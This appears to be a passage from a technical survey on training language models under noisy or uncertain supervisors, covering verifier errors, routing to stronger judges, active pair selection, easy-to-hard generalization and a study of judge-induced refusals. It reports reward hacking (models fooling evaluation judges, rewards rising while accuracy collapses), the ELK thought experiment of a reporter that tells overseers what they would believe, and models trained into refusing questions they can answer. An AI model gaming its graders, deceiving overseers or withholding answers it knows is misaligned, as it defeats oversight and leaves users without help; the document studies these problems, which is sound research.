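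Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit for checkers that accept every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers become rarer, even as reward rises, whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 51% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 22%. The average reward rises by a point, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 40% to 39.8%.

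The checker's verdicts can't show which accepted answers are wrong. If the correct and wrong answers among the accepted ones swapped places, every verdict and every update would be the same. Any correction that made wrong accepted answers rarer in one case would therefore make correct answers rarer in the other. Moya and colleagues conclude that no method using only the training record can *guarantee* fewer wrong accepted answers without also losing correct ones, and more verdicts from the same checker don't help. This limit applies to NOPO too. It may still work well where the wrong answers that pass are rare or hard to learn, but a guarantee requires outside information about which accepted answers are right, which Moya and colleagues get by auditing some of them.

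## Asking a better supervisor instead of skipping

Once a developer has a list of cases with doubtful verdicts, they can pay a better supervisor to judge some of them instead of dropping them all. In the batch of 1,000 answers, the supervisor is right on 65% of the 200 hard cases, so those verdicts are worth about 18 clean labels. Suppose the developer can buy 40 verdicts from someone who is right 95% of the time, even on hard cases. Each is worth 0.81 of a clean label. Replacing 40 of the hard verdicts raises the value of the hard cases to $40 \times 0.81 + 160 \times 0.09 \approx 47$ clean labels. Replacing 40 routine verdicts adds nothing, because those are already right 95% of the time.

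On hard cases, one of these better verdicts gives the developer as much information as nine ordinary ones. If it costs more than nine times as much, the developer learns more for the same money by collecting ordinary verdicts on new hard cases. This calculation assumes that the ordinary supervisor's mistakes are random. If they follow a pattern, the developer needs a different supervisor at almost any price.

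### Sending doubtful comparisons to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues measure a reward model's uncertainty by how far a pair of answers lies from its training data, and use that score to decide which pairs to send to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. If the score is below a threshold, training uses the reward model's own estimate of the gap between the two answers. If it is above, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1. As a control, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of pairs chosen at random. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of answer pairs. RM-Bench is the harder one because its pairs are designed so that style misleads the judge.

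| Test and share of pairs sent | None sent | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 11% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, 44% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| RewardBench, 43% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |

In the second row, random routing achieved 45% of the possible gain for 44% of the calls, while routing by uncertainty achieved 69%. Most of the improvement came in maths (from 59.5% to 83.5%) and code (from 54.2% to 78.3%). Accuracy on safety questions was already 91.2% and rose by only 1.5 points. The uncertain pairs took 3,007 seconds to judge, compared with 2,615 for the same number of random pairs, so counting calls slightly overstates the saving.

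The gains were much smaller in the language model trained on these verdicts. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each. They used a relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others and therefore needs only the gaps between scores. Sending 18% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 28.1% to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when the pairs were chosen at random. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 25.4% to 26.5%, compared with 26.0% for random choice. Fewer pairs went to the judge in the training run than in the setting that gave the best benchmark result, which explains part of the difference. But Gupta and Joshi report something similar for maths, where a verifier far more accurate than the usual rule-based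 checker added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

Xu and colleagues deliberately don't route pairs to a stronger judge just because raters are likely to split on them, since the judge can't remove that kind of doubt. Routing such pairs could do harm, because when the judge prefers one answer, the system records a gap of $\sigma^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$, with $\epsilon$ close to zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, that gap is 4.6, whereas a 55–45 split corresponds to a gap of 0.2. Unless the judge declares a tie, a question that divides people would enter training as if nearly everyone agreed on it.

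### Rules for choosing a pair

When a model can write many answers to a prompt, the developer can also choose which two the supervisor compares. Suppose an ensemble of reward models gives these estimates for three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible gaps | Chance that the first answer wins | Rules that choose this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 45% to 60% | Nearest to a tie |
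| B | 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | 18% to 92% | Most disagreement about the winner |
| C | 4 | 1 to 7 | 73% to 99.9% | Widest range; largest plausible gap |

The ensemble's predictions agree that pair A is close, so another verdict on it would add little. They disagree about pair B, so a verdict would rule out some of the ensemble's members. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind. For each prompt, the model writes sixteen answers, and 100 small scoring heads on a shared reward model predict the winner of every possible pair. The supervisor sees the pair on which those predictions vary most. When a prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the rule chose the answers "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

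Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a theoretical reason to favour pairs like B. They aim to identify the winner of every pair correctly with as few labels as possible. A pair needs no more labels once its range of plausible gaps excludes zero, however wide that range is. They therefore score each pair by the half-width of its range minus the size of its estimated gap, which gives 0.2 for A, 1.5 for B and −1 for C.

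In their example, all but one of $d$ unrelated comparisons have a gap of 1, and the remaining one has a gap of $\epsilon$. A rule based only on the width of the ranges spreads its labels evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ of them. Their rule concentrates labels on the comparison with the small gap and needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and a smallest gap of 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

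### Near-ties in theory, large gaps in practice

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared such rules on the same prompts. Thirty open models wrote answers, the rule being tested picked two per prompt, and a large language model judged them. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train one model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the DPO model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

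| How the pair was chosen | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most disagreement about the winner | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Best answer under each of two random draws of plausible scores | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Best answer under one draw, worst under another | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model over a 0.6-billion one, with no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

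DPO models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either of the rules that look for large gaps were better than those trained on 60,000 random comparisons. The paper's claim of comparable results with as little as one-sixth of the labels is based on this result. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on a full dataset chosen without active selection.

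Double Thompson sampling, in the third row, did worse than random selection on both measures. Yet it was the best method in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), an earlier study that updated only the reward model during training. How well a selection rule works may therefore depend on the pipeline.

Theory and practice differ here partly because the goals are different. Zhao and Jun want the sign of every gap, and their method can query a close pair repeatedly until the sign is settled, but a typical dataset has only one verdict per pair. If raters split 55 to 45, that verdict is worth only a hundredth of a clean label. DPO then uses it to push one answer up and the other down, even if both are good. Melikidze and colleagues found that the rules in the third row often paired two strong answers, while the large-gap rules paired a strong answer with a much weaker one. Zhao and Jun leave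 open how a better reward model translates into a better language model.

The last row of the table complicates the case for querying, because the best DPO result used no supervisor. It relied only on the assumption that a large model writes better answers than a tiny one. For DPO, much of the benefit of the large-gap rules may therefore come from clear contrasts, which a supervisor would rarely be uncertain about. Those rules save labels, but they don't recover many of the cases that a confidence filter discards.

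Asghari and colleagues pursue both goals. They ask about the pair with the most disagreement and use the verdict to improve the reward model. They then train the language model on that pair and on others that the reward model scores furthest apart. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000 verdicts using fewer than 20,000. Part of this tenfold reduction comes from updating both models after every 64 verdicts, which beat the ordinary method even with randomly chosen pairs. The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold reduction at a million verdicts, is extrapolated from fitted curves.

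In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on answers the models had just written. Their active method first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then the answer pairs with the largest gap in the model's own implicit reward. Its win rates were no better than those from random pairs, and each cycle of selecting and updating took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, Gemma-2B lost an average of 10 to 12 points on standard benchmarks under two of the judges, with huge variation between runs, but it lost almost nothing with active selection.

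The pool of answers may explain some of the conflict, because answers from thirty models of very different quality offer more to select from than answers from a single model. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, which measures the learner's uncertainty rather than a reward model's. But Asghari and colleagues also used a single model's answers and reported a gain from choosing pairs.

None of these three studies used human raters. Asghari and colleagues simulated them with a larger reward model, whose choices are only as random as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Real people may also become careless or biased on the pairs they find hardest, which would make asking about those pairs less useful.

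### Asking only when the learner is unsure

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, combine querying with the learner's own labels. Their theoretical algorithm measures how much a pair of answers differs from the pairs it has already asked about. It asks for a verdict and updates the model only if the difference exceeds a threshold. They prove that it asks fewer than roughly $d^2/\Delta^2$ questions, where $d$ is the number of features that describe an answer and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best answer and any other. This limit hardly depends on how long training runs, but it quadruples when the smallest gap halves.

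The practical version, built on DPO, trains on the model's own preferred answer when the model is confident. The theoretical version makes no update in that case. With about half the human labels, the practical version matched ordinary DPO on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons and scored 0.35 points higher on a set of standard benchmarks. However, when the model is confident but wrong, it trains on its mistake without a human checking it.

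In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Its performance rose at first, then fell sharply as the majority was wrong more and more often. Masking the prompts where the majority was wrong prevented the collapse, but a developer can't identify those prompts without knowing the right answers.

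Their method, CARE, divides the prompts into three groups. It keeps the majority answer where that looks reliable and scales the update by the estimated reliability. It buys true answers for some of the remaining prompts and drops the rest. To decide which answers to buy, it estimates how far the true advantages $A$ lie from the advantages $\tilde A$ that the majority answer would produce:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

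Suppose a model writes eight answers and five of them agree. The table gives $s$, using advantages divided by the standard deviation.

| Majority answer | Right answers among the other three | $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right | – | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 2.83 |
| Wrong | 1 | 4.88 |
| Wrong | 2 | 5.28 |
| Wrong | 3 | 5.66 |

If all eight answers are wrong, buying the true label has the same effect as dropping the prompt, which costs nothing. A purchased label is most useful when some of the model's answers are right but the majority answer is wrong. This isn't known before the label is bought, so CARE trains two small classifiers on the labels already bought to predict how reliable the majority answer is and how many minority answers are right. Their inputs include the length of the answers and how the votes are divided.

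With true labels for 20% of prompts, CARE consistently beat training on majority answers alone and came much closer to the results of training with every label. Gupta and Joshi note that getting true labels for the same share of prompts, chosen at random, did not prevent the collapse.

### A second check on rejected answers

Even when a checker gives no measure of confidence, its verdict can show where mistakes are likely. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based maths checkers accept are right, but these checkers wrongly reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. Their acceptances can therefore be trusted, whereas the program tests described earlier can be trusted only when they reject.

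In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that such a checker had rejected and asked two language models to judge them again. Both judged 38.5% of the answers correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the model's answer or the answer key, followed by differences in formatting and notation. Early in training, the checker found no right answer for about 50% of prompts, when the true figure was about 35%. So on about 15% of prompts, the model had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it.

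TinyV, a small verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, re-examines only the rejected answers and increases training time by 6%. The experiments also included models trained on easily checked questions, which are roughly what remains after a developer filters out the hard-to-verify ones. The table gives accuracy on a benchmark of hard-to-check questions and the average over four maths benchmarks, including that one.

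| Starting model | Training questions | Checker | Hard-to-check benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy to check | Rules | 53.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard to check | Rules | 58.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard to check | Rules, then TinyV | 68.7% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Easy to check | Rules | 55.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard to check | Rules | 62.7% | 57.2% |
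| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard to check | Rules, then TinyV | 69.1% | 60.0% |

Most of TinyV's benefit came on the hard-to-check questions. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed, and the maths model scored highest on one of them after training on easily checked questions. The two sets of questions also came from different sources, so the filter may explain only part of the difference between the first two rows for each model.

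A second check on rejections can only turn a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose the rules reject 100 right answers and 600 wrong ones, and the second verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It recovers 90 right answers but also accepts 30 wrong ones. If those 30 share a feature that the model can learn to produce, they could do more harm than rejecting the right answers did. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false acceptance rate is unreported.

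### Agents that ask for help

A separate line of theory studies agents that can consult a mentor at any step and must learn when they no longer need to. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a pessimistic imitator. It considers many possible models of its mentor and keeps those that have predicted the mentor best so far. For each action $a$, it takes the lowest probability that any of these leading models $\nu$ assigns, given the history $h$. It acts according to these minimums and asks the mentor with whatever probability is left over:

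$$P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\nu}\, \nu(a \mid h)$$

Suppose one model predicts that the mentor would choose the first of two actions 90% of the time, and another predicts 60%. The lower prediction is 60% for the first action and 10% for the second. These add up to 70%, so the imitator asks the remaining 30% of the time. If both models predict the same 55–45 split, the lower predictions add up to 100% and the imitator doesn't ask. How often it asks therefore depends on missing knowledge about the mentor, not on variation in the mentor's choices. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction when they route comparisons.

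As evidence accumulates, the leading models come to agree and the probability of asking falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee, an upper limit on how likely the imitator can make any event that would have been unlikely if the mentor had acted throughout.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning rely on trying every action, which is unacceptable if some mistakes can't be undone. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that an agent can learn without trying every action if it can ask a mentor for help. The agent's total shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so on average it loses less reward and asks less often as it learns. The proof assumes that what the agent learns from the mentor in one situation applies to similar ones.

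These results assume a reliable mentor. If the mentor approves every proof that leaves out a certain special case, the imitator's models will soon all predict that approval. The imitator then stops asking and approves such proofs too. The guarantee still holds, since the imitator has correctly learned what its mentor does.

### When nobody better is available

For some questions, the uncertain supervisor is already the best one the developer has, and adding similar judges may provide little new information. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes. They also cite a study in which models trained against judges that reason before answering learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them.

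The learner's own majority vote can give mostly correct rewards at first, even when most of the majority answers are wrong. In one run in the survey, only 37% of majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority. But in a larger study, every reward that a model generated for itself eventually led to collapse. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising.

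A tool can sometimes take the place of a better judge. One method in the survey accepts the majority answer to a maths problem only if a program can verify a formal proof of it. Training with this method gave an average score of 35.4 over nine benchmarks, against 35.6 for training with true answers. Asghari and colleagues suggest helping human raters instead, for example by having an AI system explain why one answer is better and asking the rater to check the explanation.

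Even a perfect supervisor has to be consulted on the right cases. In the experiment where a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", its verdicts showed no uncertainty that could have triggered a query. The researchers consulted a perfect checker on a fixed schedule. They had to consult it every second step to prevent the collapse, and the model still kept using the word.

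## What skipping teaches about hard questions

If a developer skips the supervisor's verdicts on hard questions and has nobody better to ask, the trained model will still answer hard questions. How it answers them depends on the verdicts that stayed in training.

In the batch of 1,000 answers, Judge A was equally confident in all verdicts of the same kind. Suppose instead that its confidence varies within each kind and reaches a threshold of 0.8 on 95% of routine cases, 20% of hard ones and 5% of contested ones.

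| Kind of case | Cases | Kept | Share of the data before | Share of the data after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 665 | 70% | 93.7% |
| Hard | 200 | 40 | 20% | 5.6% |
| Contested | 100 | 5 | 10% | 0.7% |

Overall coverage is 71%, which sounds moderate, but hard cases have gone from a fifth of the data to about one in eighteen.

Suppose the skipped verdicts, routine and hard alike, would have been right 60% of the time. The threshold then removes 78 of the 105 mistakes, along with 117 correct verdicts, and the 40 remaining hard verdicts are right 85% of the time. By the earlier formula, those 40 carry about as much information as 20 clean labels, and the 160 skipped hard verdicts only about as much as 6. The developer loses little information if the 40 cases resemble the 160. But if the supervisor was sure only about short proofs, the training data contain nothing about long ones,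 and the model has to generalize from the remaining data.

### Selecting on the question or on the label

A developer who drops every proof longer than two pages, whatever the verdict, selects on the question. This changes the mix of questions, but the remaining verdicts on each kind of question are still a fair sample of those the supervisor gave. A developer who skips questions based on which verdict the supervisor gave selects on the label, which also distorts the verdicts that remain.

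Let $p$ be the share of acceptances among the verdicts on some kind of question. If the developer keeps a share $s_a$ of the acceptances and a share $s_r$ of the rejections, the share of acceptances in the training data becomes

$$\frac{s_a\,p}{s_a\,p + s_r\,(1-p)}.$$

When $s_a = s_r$, this is still $p$. Suppose the supervisor accepts 100 of the 200 hard answers and rejects the other 100. It is often sure when it finds an error in a proof, but seldom sure that a long proof has none. The threshold might keep 10 acceptances and 30 rejections, which lowers the share of acceptances from 50% to 25%. A reward model trained on these 40 verdicts would learn that answers to hard questions are mostly bad, even if all 40 verdicts were right.

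A confidence threshold can select in either way. The developer can find out which by comparing the ratio of acceptances to rejections before and after applying the threshold, separately for each kind of question. Trainers who train a model only on a checker's rejections are deliberately selecting on the label.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Even when the remaining verdicts are undistorted, the model must get from easy questions to hard ones. Early evidence on this was encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after training them on easy ones, on hard ones or not at all, and computed the share of the supervision gap that easy training recovers:

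$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

If the untrained model gets 50% of the hard questions right, a model trained on hard questions gets 60%, and one trained on easy questions gets 58%, then training on easy questions achieves 80% of the improvement that training on hard questions does.

In the main experiments, with Llama-2-70B on four sets of questions, the share of the gap recovered was between 70% and 100%. It fell as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, training on 8th-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap and training on 3rd-grade questions 57%. Easy questions could be the better training data when their labels were cleaner, which is a point in favour of skipping. On science and maths questions, training on easy questions gave better results once 10% of the easy labels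 and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

Hase and colleagues counted ten worked examples in the prompt as a form of training, and never used more than a few hundred questions. They think easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and don't claim that the examples teach new skills. Their results are less reassuring for a developer who expects the model to learn a new skill from training on hard cases.

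The chess experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023) were less encouraging. They trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with the cut-off for "easy" set between 800 and 1300 on the rating scale that chess players use. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did about as well as without this training, or slightly worse. All the labels were correct, so correct labels alone were not enough to improve the models on the hardest puzzles.

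Those models are now old, and newer results are mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took their measure of difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

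Researchers sorted each of six question sets into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, the models often did worse than before fine-tuning. This pattern held in both directions, and training on the hardest group often failed to help on easy questions.

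Kordi and colleagues think earlier work overestimated generalization because it relied on human measures of difficulty, which barely match what is hard for models. For example, the number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with their measure of difficulty on one set of maths problems and at −0.08 on another. A test set that people chose as "hard" can therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model.

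Skipping removes the questions that the *supervisor* finds hard. Human raters are unsure about questions that people find hard, and skipping those probably still leaves many that are hard for the model. An AI judge is more likely to be unsure about questions that are hard for language models in general. Skipping those would then filter the data by difficulty for language models, the scale on which Kordi and colleagues found poor generalization.

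Their experiment restricts the training data more than a typical confidence filter does, though. Each model trained five times on one tenth of a question set, which was fewer than 80 questions for the smallest set. A filter leaves a mixture that includes at least some hard cases. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, and the training method seems to matter. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on 802 easier instances of procedural tasks, such as planning. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved the models on harder instances, and GRPO helped most.

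*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) also found that a mixture generally did better than either extreme. When a stronger teacher model supervised the answers a learner wrote, learners trained on a varied set of problems usually ended up ahead of those trained only on grade-school maths or only on very hard problems. This does not always hold, since Selective DPO improved by dropping the harder half of its comparisons. But the evidence gives a developer some reason to keep the 40 hard cases, and to worry if the threshold leaves none.

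### When the wrong concept is easier to learn

In these experiments, the answer the developer wanted was usually also the most natural one for a model to learn. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) removes that advantage. It compares methods that need no labels with one that learns from labels on an easy task. The second method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applies it to harder tasks.

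In one task, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of them at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change in its grammatical tense by less than 2. In another task, the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct. Nearly every method gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth.

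The probe trained on easy labels had one success. Canavan and colleagues tested how well the methods could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data with few or no malicious examples. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75. Its easy training set was balanced, so the lack of malicious examples didn't affect it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was only 0.67.

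The methods also assigned about as much confidence to normative political claims as to maths solutions. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the same experiments, adds that one method ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. The experiments did not include fine-tuning, which is how most developers would train on the easy cases, so the results raise a concern about generalization but do not measure the effect of skipping. The concern is serious because developers most need these methods where they have no correct answers to test against, and a failure there may go unnoticed.

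*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case. The experimenters pretended to prefer any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. Their method, which searches for labels that fit together according to the model's own knowledge, did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. A developer faces a milder version of this problem when their standard for hard questions doesn't appear in easy ones, because skipping the hard verdicts removes the only examples of that standard.

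### Two models that fit the same labels

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that training on an easier stand-in for a task gives information only about behaviour on the stand-in. A well-known thought experiment shows why this limitation can matter even when every label is correct.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Many of the system's plans are too complicated for people to follow, so the developers train the reporter only on simple situations where people are confident of the right answer, which amounts to skipping the doubtful ones.

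At least two reporters would do perfectly on this training data:

- The *direct translator* works out what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so the picture looks normal, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe. But in every training example, what people believed was true, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same loss. More examples of the same kind can't separate them.

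Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the honest reporter, since the predictor already contains the information that reporter needs. But they judge training methods by the worst case, rejecting any method for which they can describe one believable situation where it fails, and they can't rule out that training would produce the human simulator instead. Their argument doesn't establish how likely this is, because that depends on which reporter gradient descent finds more easily. The experiment with the endorsed maths solutions gives some reason for concern, because the opinion of a character in the prompt often prevailed over the truth.

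Skipping uncertain verdicts is still better than training on them. Christiano and colleagues point out that as soon as people make a mistake in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces the mistake. In the running example, when training includes all the routine and hard verdicts, a perfect simulator of the supervisor matches 105 more labels than a model that always reports the truth. The threshold reduces this advantage to 27 labels, so most of the supervisor's errors no longer favour imitating the supervisor.

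Skipping uncertain cases doesn't remove all of the supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor was sure about the 27 that remain, and a model can still learn them if they follow a pattern. Even with no mistakes left, the labels would fit a model that reports the truth and a model that reports what the supervisor would believe equally well. To distinguish the two, the developer needs cases where the truth differs from what the supervisor would believe, labeled by someone who knows the truth. Those are mostly hard cases, so the threshold tends to remove them too. Selective weak-to-strong training uses the student's own answer where it seems more likely to be right than the supervisor's. This avoids copying the supervisor but adds no outside evidence about what the student has learned to report.

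### Eleven rejected capitals

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what a model learns about new questions from a judge's doubts. In 814 reinforcement learning runs, they trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

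One grader was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that gave each answer a probability of being correct without seeing a reference answer. When it accepted every answer above 50%, it accepted about half of the wrong answers from the student model Llama-3.1-8B, and the student learned to answer nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold, to about 98% for Llama, so that the grader accepted about 35% of the untrained student's answers. But 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any grader that accepts only 35% of them has to reject more than half of the right ones, however well it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

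The judge rejected answers to some kinds of questions more often than others. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of the 12. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct, which was still below the threshold.

Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former states and 1% of the present-day ones. The table compares graders.

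| Grader | Known former-state capitals refused, Llama | Same, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, strict | 98% | 82% |
| Majority of five judges, equally strict | 95% | 85% |
| Answer key with random rejections added | 54% | 18% |
| The student's own vote | 11% | 9% |

The fifth row controls for strictness, using runs where "I don't know" came up about as often overall as in the runs with the strict Qwen judge. Strictness alone explains a good part of the loss for Llama, but much less of it for Qwen2.5-7B.

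#### Changing twelve verdicts

Yue and Vance tested whether the twelve training answers were responsible by replacing the judge with a fixed list of verdicts. They copied the rejections of another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo, and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers.

| Of the twelve right answers, rejected | Llama refuses | Qwen2.5-7B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
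| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four rejections among 750 questions were enough to make Llama stop answering most questions in the category. The effect also appeared with a more lenient grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. With that grader, rejecting all twelve raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%, although the models said "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of ordinary test questions.

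Students seem to refuse almost a whole category of questions when the judge rejects most of the answers in it, but very few when the judge rejects a minority. At its strict threshold, the judge OLMo-2 rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama could name correctly and 46% of the present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the former-state questions it had been able to answer, but only 5% of the present-day ones. With a more lenient threshold, the same judge still rejected 44% of the former-state answers, but its students refused only 7%.

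The jury of five judges didn't help because the judges doubted the same answers. On the dataset that included the capitals, when one strict judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. At the strict setting, the jury rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four. That is fewer than single judges rejected when they let through as many wrong answers, but Yue and Vance did not train a model with the lenient jury.

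#### What the model still knew

The training changed which questions the models answered but left most of their knowledge of the capitals intact. When Yue and Vance prevented the strict judges' students from writing "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused to answer about, and Qwen2.5-7B for 90%.

The usual statistics didn't show the loss. Per 100 new questions, the strict judges' students refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for students trained with equally frequent random rejections. The judges had changed which questions the students refused without increasing the total.

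Verdicts on single answers had much less effect on new questions. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the student tended to memorize that answer for that question only. Correct verdicts didn't carry over well either. Graders that knew the answers, including a much stronger judge, produced about one more corrected answer per hundred new questions than a grader with no outside knowledge. If this holds elsewhere, losing a few scattered, doubtful verdicts barely hurts a model on new questions, but losing or penalizing most of the verdicts on one kind of question does much more harm.

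#### The model's own vote

The grader with no outside knowledge was the student itself, before training. Yue and Vance sampled 32 of its answers to each training question. If at least 20 matched, Yue and Vance treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over three sets of questions and both students, training with this grader scored 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale than training with the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. None of the 18 runs collapsed, unlike the runs described earlier in which models generated their own rewards, probably because the vote took place only once, before training, so the student could not shift the majority towards its own mistakes.

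The method failed in one of the six combinations, where it scored 3.4 points below the answer key. The student was overconfident, and its answers reached 50% accuracy only when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Raising the number of samples that had to agree to 27 fixed this, but finding the right number requires some labelled questions. Requiring all 32 to agree brought back part of the original problem, and Llama refused 59% of the questions about former-state capitals whose answers it knew.

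The study covers only short factual questions and small models. Most comparisons used two to six runs, and at lenient thresholds the loss varied widely between runs. Yue and Vance confirmed the effect for a second category, questions about which country a place is in. The effect was weaker in three smaller student models. A first attempt to extend the work to open-ended requests never reached training, because the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories.

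### Would skipping have saved the capitals?

Yue and Vance's experiment shows what happens when a trainer scores every doubtful answer as a failure instead of skipping it. An answer with a 96% chance of being right got zero, the same score as an answer the judge was sure was wrong. Masking the doubtful answers would have changed the updates.

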